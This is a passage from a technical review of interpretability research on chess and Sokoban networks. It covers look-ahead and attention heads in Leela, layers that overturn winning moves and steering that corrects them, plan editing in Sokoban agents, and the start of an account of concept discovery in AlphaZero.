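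The critic had considered a filter of this kind. He decided against it because people could object that he had picked problems transformers are bad at and then shown that a larger transformer is bad at them too. Many correct answers may be lucky without the filter, but using it limits the results to a small and unusual set of positions.

Jenner and the critic disagreed less on the broader question than the critic's conclusion suggests. The critic thought his findings ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's success at solving puzzles and predicting results. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and had never claimed more. He objected to "ruled out" because the critic's problems were as specially selected as his own puzzles. He also said that most of Leela's weights probably store knowledge and patterns instead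 of a crisp algorithm.

Their remaining disagreement was partly about definitions. The critic believes that a network which has really learned to search no longer needs much of its stored knowledge, so training should have a turning point when that knowledge begins to shrink. Researchers have seen something like this in small networks trained on toy tasks, but he doubts that it happens in Leela. Jenner imagines a range from a table of memorised answers to an exhaustive search with no judgement. He sees no turning point on it and places Leela far from both ends.

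The critic also suggested testing this by retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general procedure for following moves should transfer to this task better than a store of patterns learned from competitive games. Jenner expected Leela to learn faster than a new network, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition. He couldn't think of an experiment on which he and the critic would clearly predict different results.

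A poor final value estimate also doesn't rule out that an earlier layer favoured the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which a middle layer favours the winning move but the final output does not. Researchers had to return to Leela's internals to learn more about how the network reaches its output.

### Different machinery for different patterns

Cruz labeled each group of puzzles with a number that shows which moves land on the same square. The first move's square is 1, and each new square gets the next digit. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the puzzle is a 123. In a 122, the player's second move captures the piece the opponent just moved. Longer puzzles have longer labels, such as 11223 for five moves.

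Cruz used the notation to test whether later moves matter in the same way as the 3rd. He patched the target square of the 5th move in groups of at least 50 puzzles and found an effect in most groups. It was strong in 11223, moderate in 11234 and almost absent in 11233. In three-move puzzles, the effect of the 3rd move follows the same order, with the largest in 112, then 123, then 122.

A future move's target square matters most when the move follows the opponent's capture of the piece the player has just moved. It matters least when the future move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz found this order by looking at the results, so its fit to the same results is weak support. The seven-move puzzles are a somewhat better check because they come from a separate set of about 2,200, selected with a looser filter. The order holds only partly in that set. The 7th move's target square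 still matters least when the move captures the piece that has just moved, but the other two types have about the same effect.

According to the study's summary, Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, four of them the player's own. The evidence for the 7th move is weak. Patching its target square had a small effect, and in group 1123456 a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz describes the 7th move as close to Leela's limit. Probe accuracy also fell with distance among the nearer moves, except that it was lower for the opponent's 4th move than for the player's 5th.

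The attention heads specialise too. L12H12, the head that links h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle, also carries information from the target square of the 5th move to that of the 1st in groups 11223 and 11234. In other five-move groups, such as 11222 and 12223, L12H12 has little effect, while L12H17, in the same layer, has a strong one. Unlike L12H12, L12H17 matters more when the line does not end in checkmate. A third head, L13H3, has a weaker effect in some puzzles that begin with a sacrifice. In three-move puzzles of type 122, no single head has much effect.

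This division of labour suggests machinery that is specific to certain patterns. There is no obvious reason for a general procedure for following moves to treat a mate differently from the win of a queen, or a sacrifice differently from a quiet move. But the patterns are more general than memorised positions, because the same head responds to the same relation between squares whether it occurs at moves 1 to 3 or at moves 3 to 5, and the pieces and squares differ from puzzle to puzzle. This fits Jenner's middle ground better than either extreme. However, Cruz's account of L12H12 fails for group 12334, and he thinks the head may be doing something else entirely in group 12344. He concludes that he can't tell whether the behaviour is planning or "sophisticated pattern matching".

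### Following one line or comparing several

A network might examine a single promising sequence and, if it fails, fall back on some safe move without examining where that leads. That would be look-ahead but not search, which requires comparing several lines. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes does this, but his team had only anecdotal evidence.

Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela splits its probability between two lines. He started from 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles and required that Leela give each of two first moves at least 30%. Within each line, it also had to give the reply and the 3rd move at least 70%. One of the lines had to be the correct one, neither could be a quick mate, and the 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. This left 609 puzzles. The altered boards for patching had to make both first moves less attractive, so that the alteration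 would not favour one line.

Overwriting the target square of one line's first move consistently made Leela more likely to play the other line's first move. This is close to inevitable, since Leela scores a move partly from its target square. More interestingly, overwriting the target square of a line's *third* move, which disrupts information about the end of that line, often had the same effect.

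The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 609 puzzles. Cruz shows results for four groups, which contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela also noticeably preferred one of the two first moves from the start.

The shift is also hard to interpret because Leela's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's score makes the others more probable. Suppose A and B each have 50%, and overwriting a square lowers B's score by 0.5 without changing A's score. A's probability still rises to 62%. Cruz reports log odds, which include this automatic effect. The raw scores before normalisation would show whether disrupting B changes how Leela rates A.

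The ablations suggest that Leela mostly does not pass information between the two lines. Attention head L12H12 linked the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's within each line but did not significantly link one line to the other, and Cruz concludes that Leela processes them independently. This supports the view that Leela represents two continuations at once and that each affects the score of its own first move. Leela may compare the lines only at the end, when it picks the move with the higher score. A network with two stored patterns that both matched the position would behave the same way, so this result does little to settle whether Leela looks ahead or recognizes patterns.

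Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4 by a different method. They trained simpler components to imitate each layer, which broke the activations down into thousands of features, such as one that marks the squares an opposing rook defends. For each of Leela's top two moves in a position, they then found the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7.05% (shared features divided by all features in either set), compared with 0.17% for random sets. In positions where Leela clearly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63%, and switching off a feature affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move. These results are for candidates for the current move, so they don't measure how far ahead Leela follows each one.

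### How chess networks handle unfamiliar positions

The dispute began with a prediction about positions unlike those in training, and the Leela studies offer little evidence about such positions. The closest evidence in Cruz's work comes from a few positions he made himself. He wanted puzzles of type 112 in which two different first moves both lead to mate in two, but found none among Lichess's four million puzzles. In one position he made, Leela chose neither mate, although the position looks simple. Head L12H12 still linked the relevant squares, but weakly. When Cruz changed the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mates and the links grew much stronger. The head therefore seems to work in a kind of position that may never have appeared in Leela's training, although the network as a whole was unreliable there. A few handmade examples can't show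 how general either finding is.

In the most systematic test, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025) trained another chess transformer, with 270 million weights, to copy Stockfish's choices in about 525 million positions. They first removed from the training data every position that can only arise after a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on 1,000 puzzles with such combinations of pieces and 1,000 without.

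The network did only slightly worse on the unfamiliar puzzles. It chose Stockfish's move in 67.7% of them, compared with 70.5% of the familiar ones, and found the whole solution in 54.7%, compared with 58.8%. This is evidence against the network relying on patterns so narrow that an extra queen would make them useless. It is weaker evidence for look-ahead, because the extra piece may leave a familiar tactic intact elsewhere on the board.

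The network did worse in positions further from ordinary chess. On artificial boards with up to four white rooks and fifteen white knights, it still made legal moves 90.2% of the time but chose Stockfish's move only 2% of the time. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it dropped from third to fifth of six players in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, but its rating against opponents on Lichess was about the same as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish searches equally well from any starting position, while people, like the network, lose the help of memorised openings. On this evidence, the network's ability to follow the rules generalises further than its ability to choose good moves. The network, rated about 1550 on Lichess, is also much weaker than Leela, and the researchers did not examine its internals.

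Work from 2026 has not closed this gap. The mate tests of BT4 use ordinary Lichess positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) includes positions designed to break familiar patterns, many of them unlikely or impossible in games between strong players, but it is mainly about language models. The patching experiments could be repeated on such positions. If the target square of the 3rd move mattered as much there as in the Lichess puzzles, the pattern account would be harder to defend.

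### Editing a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a family of networks that learn the game from rewards alone, with no separate search program and no built-in model of what each action does. These networks pass their activations through the same layers several times before each action and carry them over to the next action.

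Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs formed connected routes across the board. In some levels, the outputs first showed an obvious route that would fail, then a longer one that worked.

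The researchers then edited the agent's plan. In 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and it normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" at the squares on the short path and, at the first square of the long path, its direction for a step. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of trials. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%. In another 200 levels, a similar edit to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

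In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes, because certain grids of activations mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in a given direction. By editing the grids for boxes, they could make the agent take a different action of their choosing in 86% of cases. Clearing the stored contents of all 59 grids that hold the plan lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the 37 other grids lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of grids, the researchers also cleared a random 37 of the 59, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

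The researchers could also explain how the network builds and revises its plan. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other, and when the researchers cut the connections responsible, both stayed active. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and they reasoned that longer routes on larger boards would need stronger extension. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.4 allowed the agent to solve a 40 by 40 level.

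The chess studies have nothing equivalent, since neither Cruz nor Jenner and colleagues wrote a chosen future move into Leela's activations and got the network to play the move that prepares it. When Cruz disrupted one of two lines, Leela did shift towards the other, which resembles the part of the Sokoban edit that erased the short path.

Lin and colleagues made the closest attempt to write a plan into the network. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7, and BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.75%. They took the feature that marks defence by a black rook, which was active on g7, and copied it to h7, where it was inactive. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%, as expected if the network now treated h7 as defended. However, this edit changed the network's representation of the present board, not a plan for later moves.

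A comparable experiment in chess would take a puzzle with two good lines, strengthen the representation of one line's 3rd move, and check whether Leela switches to that line's 1st move. This would be harder than in Sokoban because a chess plan depends on the opponent's reply. Strengthening the representation of a rook move to h4, for example, might have no effect unless the activations for the rest of the board also supported the mate.

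## Why does Leela sometimes reject a winning move it has already found?

The look-ahead experiments mostly used puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that it gets wrong, and found thousands in which an earlier layer favours the winning move but the final output favours a worse one. They argue that Leela finds these moves by look-ahead and then rejects them because its late layers favour safe play. There is good evidence that the last layer often overturns the right choice, but weaker evidence that the earlier layers found the move by look-ahead or that a preference for safety explains the change.

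### Reading a move from each layer

The researchers used the logit lens, a method from work on language models. A logit is the raw score of a possible output before the network converts scores into probabilities. The lens takes the activations after some layer and feeds them into the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. For Leela, this gives a full set of move probabilities at every layer, as if the network had stopped there.

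Leela's design complicates this. Each layer has two steps, attention between squares and then a feed-forward update of each square's own numbers. After each step, Leela adds the result to the existing activations and rescales the sum. If h is the list of numbers for a square and F(h) is what the step computes, the new list is

rescale(2.34 × h + F(h)).

The output stage works on numbers that have passed through all these rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues therefore kept the rescalings in the later layers and set F(h) to zero in each of those layers. They also removed the constants that the later rescalings would add. Keeping the constants instead changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

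Other versions of the method train a small translator for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the final output as closely as possible. This would tend to hide the differences the researchers were looking for.

The untrained readings make sense as chess. In a tournament between the layers, each playing its top move, ratings rose with depth:

| Reading taken after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
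|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The last layer adds about 600 rating points. Under the usual rating formula, the full network should score about 97% against its own layer 13. So any explanation of why the last layer discards winning moves must also be consistent with the fact that it greatly improves Leela's play overall.

### What counts as a forgotten puzzle

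A forgotten puzzle is one whose solution is Leela's top choice at the input or at some layer before the last, but not in the final output. The researchers applied the weak-network filter from the first look-ahead study to the same Lichess collection and found 8,648 such puzzles. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played.

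In one of these puzzles, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Layer 12 gives the capture a probability of 88.3%, but this falls to 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, where the top choice is a queen retreat to c8. In another, White can win the queen by sacrificing a rook on g7. The sacrifice has a probability of 82.7% at layer 10 but 31.6% in the final output, behind a quiet king move at 53.0%.

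Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The solution is a capture in 78.0% of the puzzles and a check in 76.9%, whereas Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3%. The best line ends in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those are mates in two.

The filter favours sacrifices even among puzzles that Leela solves, which partly explains the high figure for sacrifices. In the researchers' unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, which allows a fairer comparison, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. Leela therefore does seem to forget sacrifices more often than other solutions.

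Leela may not have "found" all these moves. A puzzle qualifies if the solution is the top move at even one layer, by any margin, and the early layers strongly favour captures. In the mate in two, layer 0 gives 98% of its probability to four queen captures, one of which happens to be correct, but it has surely not calculated a mate. By layer 12 the other three captures have less than 6% between them, so later layers have separated the correct capture from the others.

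The top-ranked move also changes between layers in puzzles that Leela solves. In one, the winning knight sacrifice ranks first at layer 6, then falls behind a check that loses the queen. It ranks first again at layer 11, falls behind a rook move at layer 12, and finishes with a probability of 87.6%. With 15 readings before the last layer, some puzzles will count as forgotten just because the right move happened to rank first in one of them.

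A stricter count includes only the 3,781 puzzles (43.7%) in which the solution still leads after layer 13. After the last layer's attention step, the solution leads in 63.4% of all forgotten puzzles. By definition, it leads in none of them after the feed-forward step that follows, so much of the overturning happens in that final step.

### Did look-ahead find the move?

If early heuristics had ranked the solution first by luck, information about later moves should matter little. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues used forgotten puzzles to repeat the three main tests from Jenner and colleagues. Leela gives the solution some probability even when it ranks another move higher, so the researchers could still measure whether an intervention lowered that probability.

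Activation patching gave the same pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Overwriting the target square of the 3rd move had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects from overwriting a random square. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 usable puzzles. The standard is more lenient than the control in the first study, because a random square usually has little to do with the solution.

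The second test cut the single link in head L12H12 from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st. It covered 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present by the patching measure and the solution still led after layer 13. The researchers read the policy at that layer, before the last layer could interfere:

| Links removed | Solution loses the lead | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
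| The single look-ahead link in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| The head's other 4,095 links | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The head's strongest other link | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The controls change the top move fairly often because many of these leads are narrow. The solution's median probability at this layer is only 39%. Even so, the look-ahead link matters much more than the rest of the head combined.

Leela also has a partial backup. The researchers tested four other heads that Cruz had connected with look-ahead, and two of them, L12H17 and L13H3, showed a similar pattern. When the researchers cut the look-ahead links in both L12H12 and L13H3, the solution was no longer Leela's top move in 44.4% of the 2,068 puzzles, compared with 7.5% when they cut each head's strongest other link.

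These are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes. But they show that look-ahead links decided the move in only a minority of the forgotten puzzles. In the rest, the information may have taken another route, or the solution may have ranked first for simpler reasons, such as being a capture or a check.

In the third test, a probe identified the target square of the 3rd move in 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. The researchers had to give this probe the correct target of the 1st move, since Leela's choice was wrong. Someone who already knows the right 1st move can therefore usually read the target of the 3rd from Leela's activations.

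The value output gives a reason to doubt that Leela has recognised the win. In the forgotten puzzles, it gives an average of 21.6% to a win, 42.1% to a draw and 36.3% to a loss. After the correct move, its estimate of a win rises to 75.6%. In the mate in two, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the solution above the position after the move Leela prefers, but Leela would have to run a separate pass on each resulting position to use this information.

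Sandmann and colleagues explain the low initial estimate by comparing the two outputs. If V is the value of a position under a policy that gives move m the probability π(m), then

V(position) = Σ π(m) × V(position after m).

In forgotten puzzles, Leela's policy output gives the solution an average probability of 16.9%, and its value output gives the position after the solution an average 75.7% chance of winning. Weighted by its probability, the solution contributes 12.8 percentage points to the expected chance of winning, and the other moves bring the total to 23.0%. This is close to the 21.6% that the value output gives directly for the puzzle position. The two outputs are therefore consistent with each other, but both are wrong about the puzzle.

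We can't infer from this consistency what the middle layers had worked out. A layer can rank a sacrifice first because such moves often succeed, without representing that this one wins by force. Reading the value output at the layers that rank the solution first would help to show whether they represent the forced win.

### A preference for safe play

To find out what changes in the late layers, the researchers needed a measure of how much each layer favours safe moves. They borrowed one from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that scores a position with hand-written terms for things like king safety and threats against pieces. For each legal move, they calculated how much it changes a term c, then averaged over the layer's move probabilities. This gives the layer's concept preference:

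Δc(layer) = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position)].

Suppose a quiet move improves the player's king safety by 10 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 30. A layer that gives the quiet move 40% and the sacrifice 60% has a preference of 4 − 18 = −14. If a later layer gives them 80% and 20%, its preference is 8 − 6 = +2. The positions are the same, so the difference comes entirely from how the layers weight the moves.

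The researchers did this calculation for 10,000 positions from games between engines and focused on four terms: the safety of each king and the threats made by each side. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent or expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the policy shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

Leela's playing strength rises sharply over the same layers, so the shift towards safety may be part of what makes the late layers better in ordinary positions. A preference that helps in most games could still lead Leela to the wrong move in puzzles, where the solution is often an unusual sacrifice. But the correlation doesn't show that the preference causes the forgetting, since many other things change in those layers too.

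### Steering against it

The researchers tested the cause by steering. For each term and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the concept preference of the final output. They averaged this over the 10,000 game positions and all 64 squares to get one direction, v, of length 1. They then added it to every square:

h′ = h + α × (average length of h) × v.

The strength α ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, with negative values making Leela favour the concept less. The researchers calculated the directions without using any puzzles, but they used the general set of 10,000 puzzles to choose the concept, the layer and the strength.

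The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to limiting the opponent's threats, with α = −0.5 at layer 13, just before the last layer. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. To check that this gain did not come from trying many settings and reporting the best, the researchers repeatedly chose the setting on a random half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half. When they chose from all the concepts and layers this way, Leela solved 92.3% of the puzzles in the unused halves. The chosen concept was related to safety in all 200 splits, and was opponent threats at layer 13 in 180 of them.

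They then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, after removing 53 that were also in the general set. Steering recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595. This is the study's most impressive result, because the researchers had fixed the intervention before trying it on these puzzles and the effect went in the direction their account predicted.

As a control, the researchers tested fifty random directions, choosing each one's strength from the same options and testing it on puzzles not used to make that choice. Three of the four safety-related concepts did much better than the random average at nearly every layer, while the fourth, own king safety, helped only in the last layers. The improvement therefore depends on which direction is used, not just on disturbing the network.

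But random directions are a weak control, because they have no special connection with Leela's choice of move, while the steering directions were calculated to change it. Directions for other chess concepts are a stronger control, and several of them also beat the random average. The researchers suspected that some concepts might simply mark captures, checks or sacrifices, so that steering would make those moves more likely whatever their risk. They measured how well each concept distinguishes such moves from other candidates. Concepts that did this better also tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. The concept for opponent threats still did much better than expected from this correlation, and was the largest outlier of the 31 concepts compared.

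### Does steering remove an obstacle or just make Leela aggressive?

Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which would not be expected if it only stopped the last layer from overturning a solution Leela had already found. An earlier version of the paper, with slightly different counts, reports 510 puzzles gained, with steering recovering 61.7% of the forgotten puzzles and 33.5% of those no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 45% of the gained puzzles had not been solved at any layer and so fall outside the group that the account was meant to explain.

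Making the network more aggressive in general would produce this result. Puzzle solutions tend to be forcing moves, so a network that is more inclined to attack will solve more puzzles, whether or not it had worked out the solutions. A forgotten puzzle is also easier to recover than an ordinary missed one if the right move is already a close second. The recovery rate of 71.7% is therefore an upper limit on how often steering restored a solution that look-ahead had found.

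The logit lens may miss some solutions, as work on language models suggests. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In one version of the Llama model, the best place to add the direction was around layer 5, but the lens did not reveal the answer until layer 30. Leela might likewise hold the beginnings of a solution that none of its layers ranks first. That would explain some of the 34.4%, but it would also make the lens an unreliable guide to which puzzles Leela has solved internally.

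Sandmann and colleagues found some support for their account by steering much earlier. Pushing layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.1%, nearly as high as with the best late setting, though Leela now failed 186 puzzles it had solved before. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that the push recovered, the solution's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the last layer. The early push therefore worked mostly by changing what the last layer did, not by leading the middle layers to a stronger solution.

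This locates the effect but doesn't settle its cause, because a general preference for attacking moves could also act mainly in the last layer. A sharper test would use positions in which a sacrifice looks attractive but fails. Leela should still reject these sacrifices if steering only removes an obstacle to sound solutions, but should start playing them if steering makes it more aggressive. The 129 lost puzzles show that steering does some harm, but a puzzle collection probably understates it because so many of the solutions are forcing moves.

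The explanation is also partly circular. The researchers count avoiding sacrifices and preferring quiet moves as parts of safe play, so saying that Leela rejects a sacrifice because it prefers safe play partly restates the pattern. The results for opponent threats add more than a restatement, because steering with that concept works better than its connection with types of move would suggest. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference.

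### What training aimed for

Leela's policy is trained to match the visits of a tree search, so its last layer could have learned to favor quiet moves in these puzzles if the search visited them most. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on each forgotten puzzle, with the settings of the run that had produced the network's training data. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. Leela's final output gave that move a median probability of 15.9%.

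The search in this check used the finished network, so the targets in actual training may have been less accurate. But those targets would have to be very different for the quiet move to be the right answer. The value output's low estimates are also a mistake by this standard, because it learns from the results of games played with search, and a player who finds the correct move in these positions should usually win.

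Training adjusts one set of weights for all positions, and can tolerate a mistake in rare positions if the same weights help elsewhere. The researchers compared each layer's probabilities with the search's visits, using the same measure of error as in training, where lower is better:

| | Error after layer 13 | Error of final output |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved puzzles | 1.026 | 0.523 |

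The last layer adds about 0.51 to the error in the average forgotten puzzle and removes about 0.50 in the average solved one. The study has 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, so the last layer reduces the error overall. The comparison exaggerates both effects because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right. Still, it shows how training could keep a last layer that rejects thousands of correct solutions.

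Late layers in language models can also lose a right answer or correct a wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines questions that models answer wrongly although the right answer is readable from their middle layers. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes late layers that correct earlier mistakes. In its test on a Qwen model, weakening the late layers changed the answer in 48% of the cases where the middle layers had gone furthest wrong, and in none of the cases where they had gone least wrong.

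### Tree search recovers the solution

Leela normally plays with tree search, which corrects nearly all of these mistakes. The researchers ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions it could examine. They also tested a version that took its policy from layer 13 and kept the value output unchanged.

| Forgotten puzzles solved, by positions examined | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
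|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the last layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Policy from layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

Search succeeds because the policy gives the solution enough probability for the search to try it, and the value output usually rates the resulting position correctly. The training search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, and in most of those the value output rated the position after the correct move as losing. Search can make up for a policy that underrates a move only if the network evaluates the positions that follow more accurately. The Go program KataGo also has weaknesses that more search does not fix.

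Using the layer 13 policy makes little difference once the search is large. On solved puzzles, it does worse when the search is limited to one position, finding 76.7% of the solutions, but it finds 98.6% when the limit is eight. The override matters mostly when Leela plays with little or no search, which is how the look-ahead studies examined Leela.

### Predicting play from a correct mechanism

The first look-ahead study described how Leela carries information from the 3rd move back to the 1st. Most of the forgotten puzzles show signs of the same mechanism, so someone who used it to predict Leela's play would expect Leela to play the solution in those puzzles, but it never does. If they made this prediction for all 32,249 solved and forgotten puzzles, they would be wrong in about 27%, even though they had correctly identified part of Leela's computation.

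The prediction would be right in about 99% of the forgotten puzzles if the full engine could examine 2,048 positions. But a chess player who knew nothing about attention heads would make the same prediction, because Leela is very strong when it uses search. Knowing the mechanism helps most where the engine's strength is a poor guide to its choice of move, and predictions there must also account for the other influences on that choice.

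The safe-play account is preliminary. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they tried, but they tested the cause in only one network. Lin and colleagues studied a similar mistake in BT4. In the position they edited, White's queen can give mate on h7, but BT4 prefers a pawn capture, to which it assigns a probability of 35.8%. They attributed this preference to excessive weight on defensive considerations involving the pawn on g2. Their explanation covers one position and was proposed after the mistake was known.

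The steering experiment tested a prediction about an intervention, and the prediction held on puzzles that had not been used to choose that intervention. It did not test whether the safe-play account can predict which positions Leela will get wrong. A harder test would use the account to predict which new puzzles Leela will solve and which it will forget, based only on the position and the middle layers, before checking the final output. To be useful, these predictions would have to be more accurate than a simple rule such as "Leela misses sacrifices when a quiet move is available".

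## How were new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that no chess player had named, and then teach them to people. The studies of Leela instead look at how the network computes something players already understand, such as a sacrifice followed by mate. The DeepMind researchers first checked whether AlphaZero had learned any human chess concepts.

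### Known concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read human concepts from the network's activations. Some concepts were terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether the player still has both bishops. Each probe was a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on 30,000 others.

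For many concepts, the probes did poorly until AlphaZero had completed about 32,000 of its million training steps. After that point in training, accuracy rose through the first ten or so layers of the network and then levelled off. Probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network did much worse, so training had made the information easier to read. The overlap with human ideas is more striking because AlphaZero had learned only from its own games.

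McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind find "correlation and not causation". In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) show that a network can choose bad moves even when probes find the relevant concepts in its activations. They studied Maia-2, which predicts the move a person with a given rating would play. They tested it on positions where it predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Its accuracy in finding the best move was 14.4% in the lowest rating band and 89.4% in the highest, but probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate at every rating.

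These probes also can't be used to discover new concepts, because someone has to define each concept first. McGrath and colleagues made one attempt to find concepts without defining them, using a standard method that splits activations into parts that add up to the original. They could not explain most of the parts it found in the later layers. Their probes had also stopped improving by those layers, so they suspected that the layers either select the move or compute something that was not on their list of concepts.

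### Positions on which two versions disagree

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts missing from such lists. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, called a concept vector. Many details of their method come from a longer version they released in 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

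The researchers first had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a variety of openings. They then compared its policy output with that of an earlier version, rated 75 points lower, and kept the 3,974 positions in which the two preferred different moves. Under the usual rating formula, a 75-point lead gives an expected score of about 61% (the 2023 version of the paper gives 68%). The earlier version was therefore already very strong, and the differences between the two arose late in AlphaZero's training.

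Some of these disagreements may not reflect differences in knowledge. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and compared the resulting networks in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. One network gave the first reply a probability of 92.8%, while another gave the second 89.2%. Two versions from a single training run might also differ over moves of equal value.

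For each position, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's tree search and compared the line it preferred with one it had examined and rejected. To exclude near-ties, they required the rejected line to be at least 0.20 worse in value, on a scale from −1 to 1, or to have clearly fewer visits. The lines were five or ten moves long. They reasoned that if AlphaZero clearly prefers one line, the positions along it probably contain more of a useful concept, or less of a harmful one. To narrow down the concept, they also used rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line after a few moves.

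### Finding the sparsest vector

The next step is to find a vector v that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected lines throughout. Write z⁺(t) for the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) for those at the same step of rejected line j. The problem is then to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. The researchers try to remove irrelevant information by keeping this sum small, which pushes most entries to zero. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, they reverse the inequality.

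As printed, the problem has the trivial solution v = 0, which scores every position zero, satisfies every inequality, and minimizes ‖v‖₁. A working version needs some further condition, so the invented example below requires the preferred line to lead by at least 1 at each step. It uses three activations per position. Line A is rejected from the start, and line B leaves the preferred line after step 1.

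| Position | Activations | Score with v = (0.5, 0, 0) | Score with v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, step 1 | (4, 2, 1) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Line A, step 1 | (2, 1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Preferred line, step 2 | (5, 3, 3) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Line A, step 2 | (2, 4, 3) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Line B, step 2 | (5, 1, 3) | 2.5 | 3.0 |

With line A alone, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation. The vector (0.4, 0.1, −0.1) would also work, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Line B rules out (0.5, 0, 0), because with that vector line B ties with the preferred line at step 2. The smallest vector that satisfies all three comparisons is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

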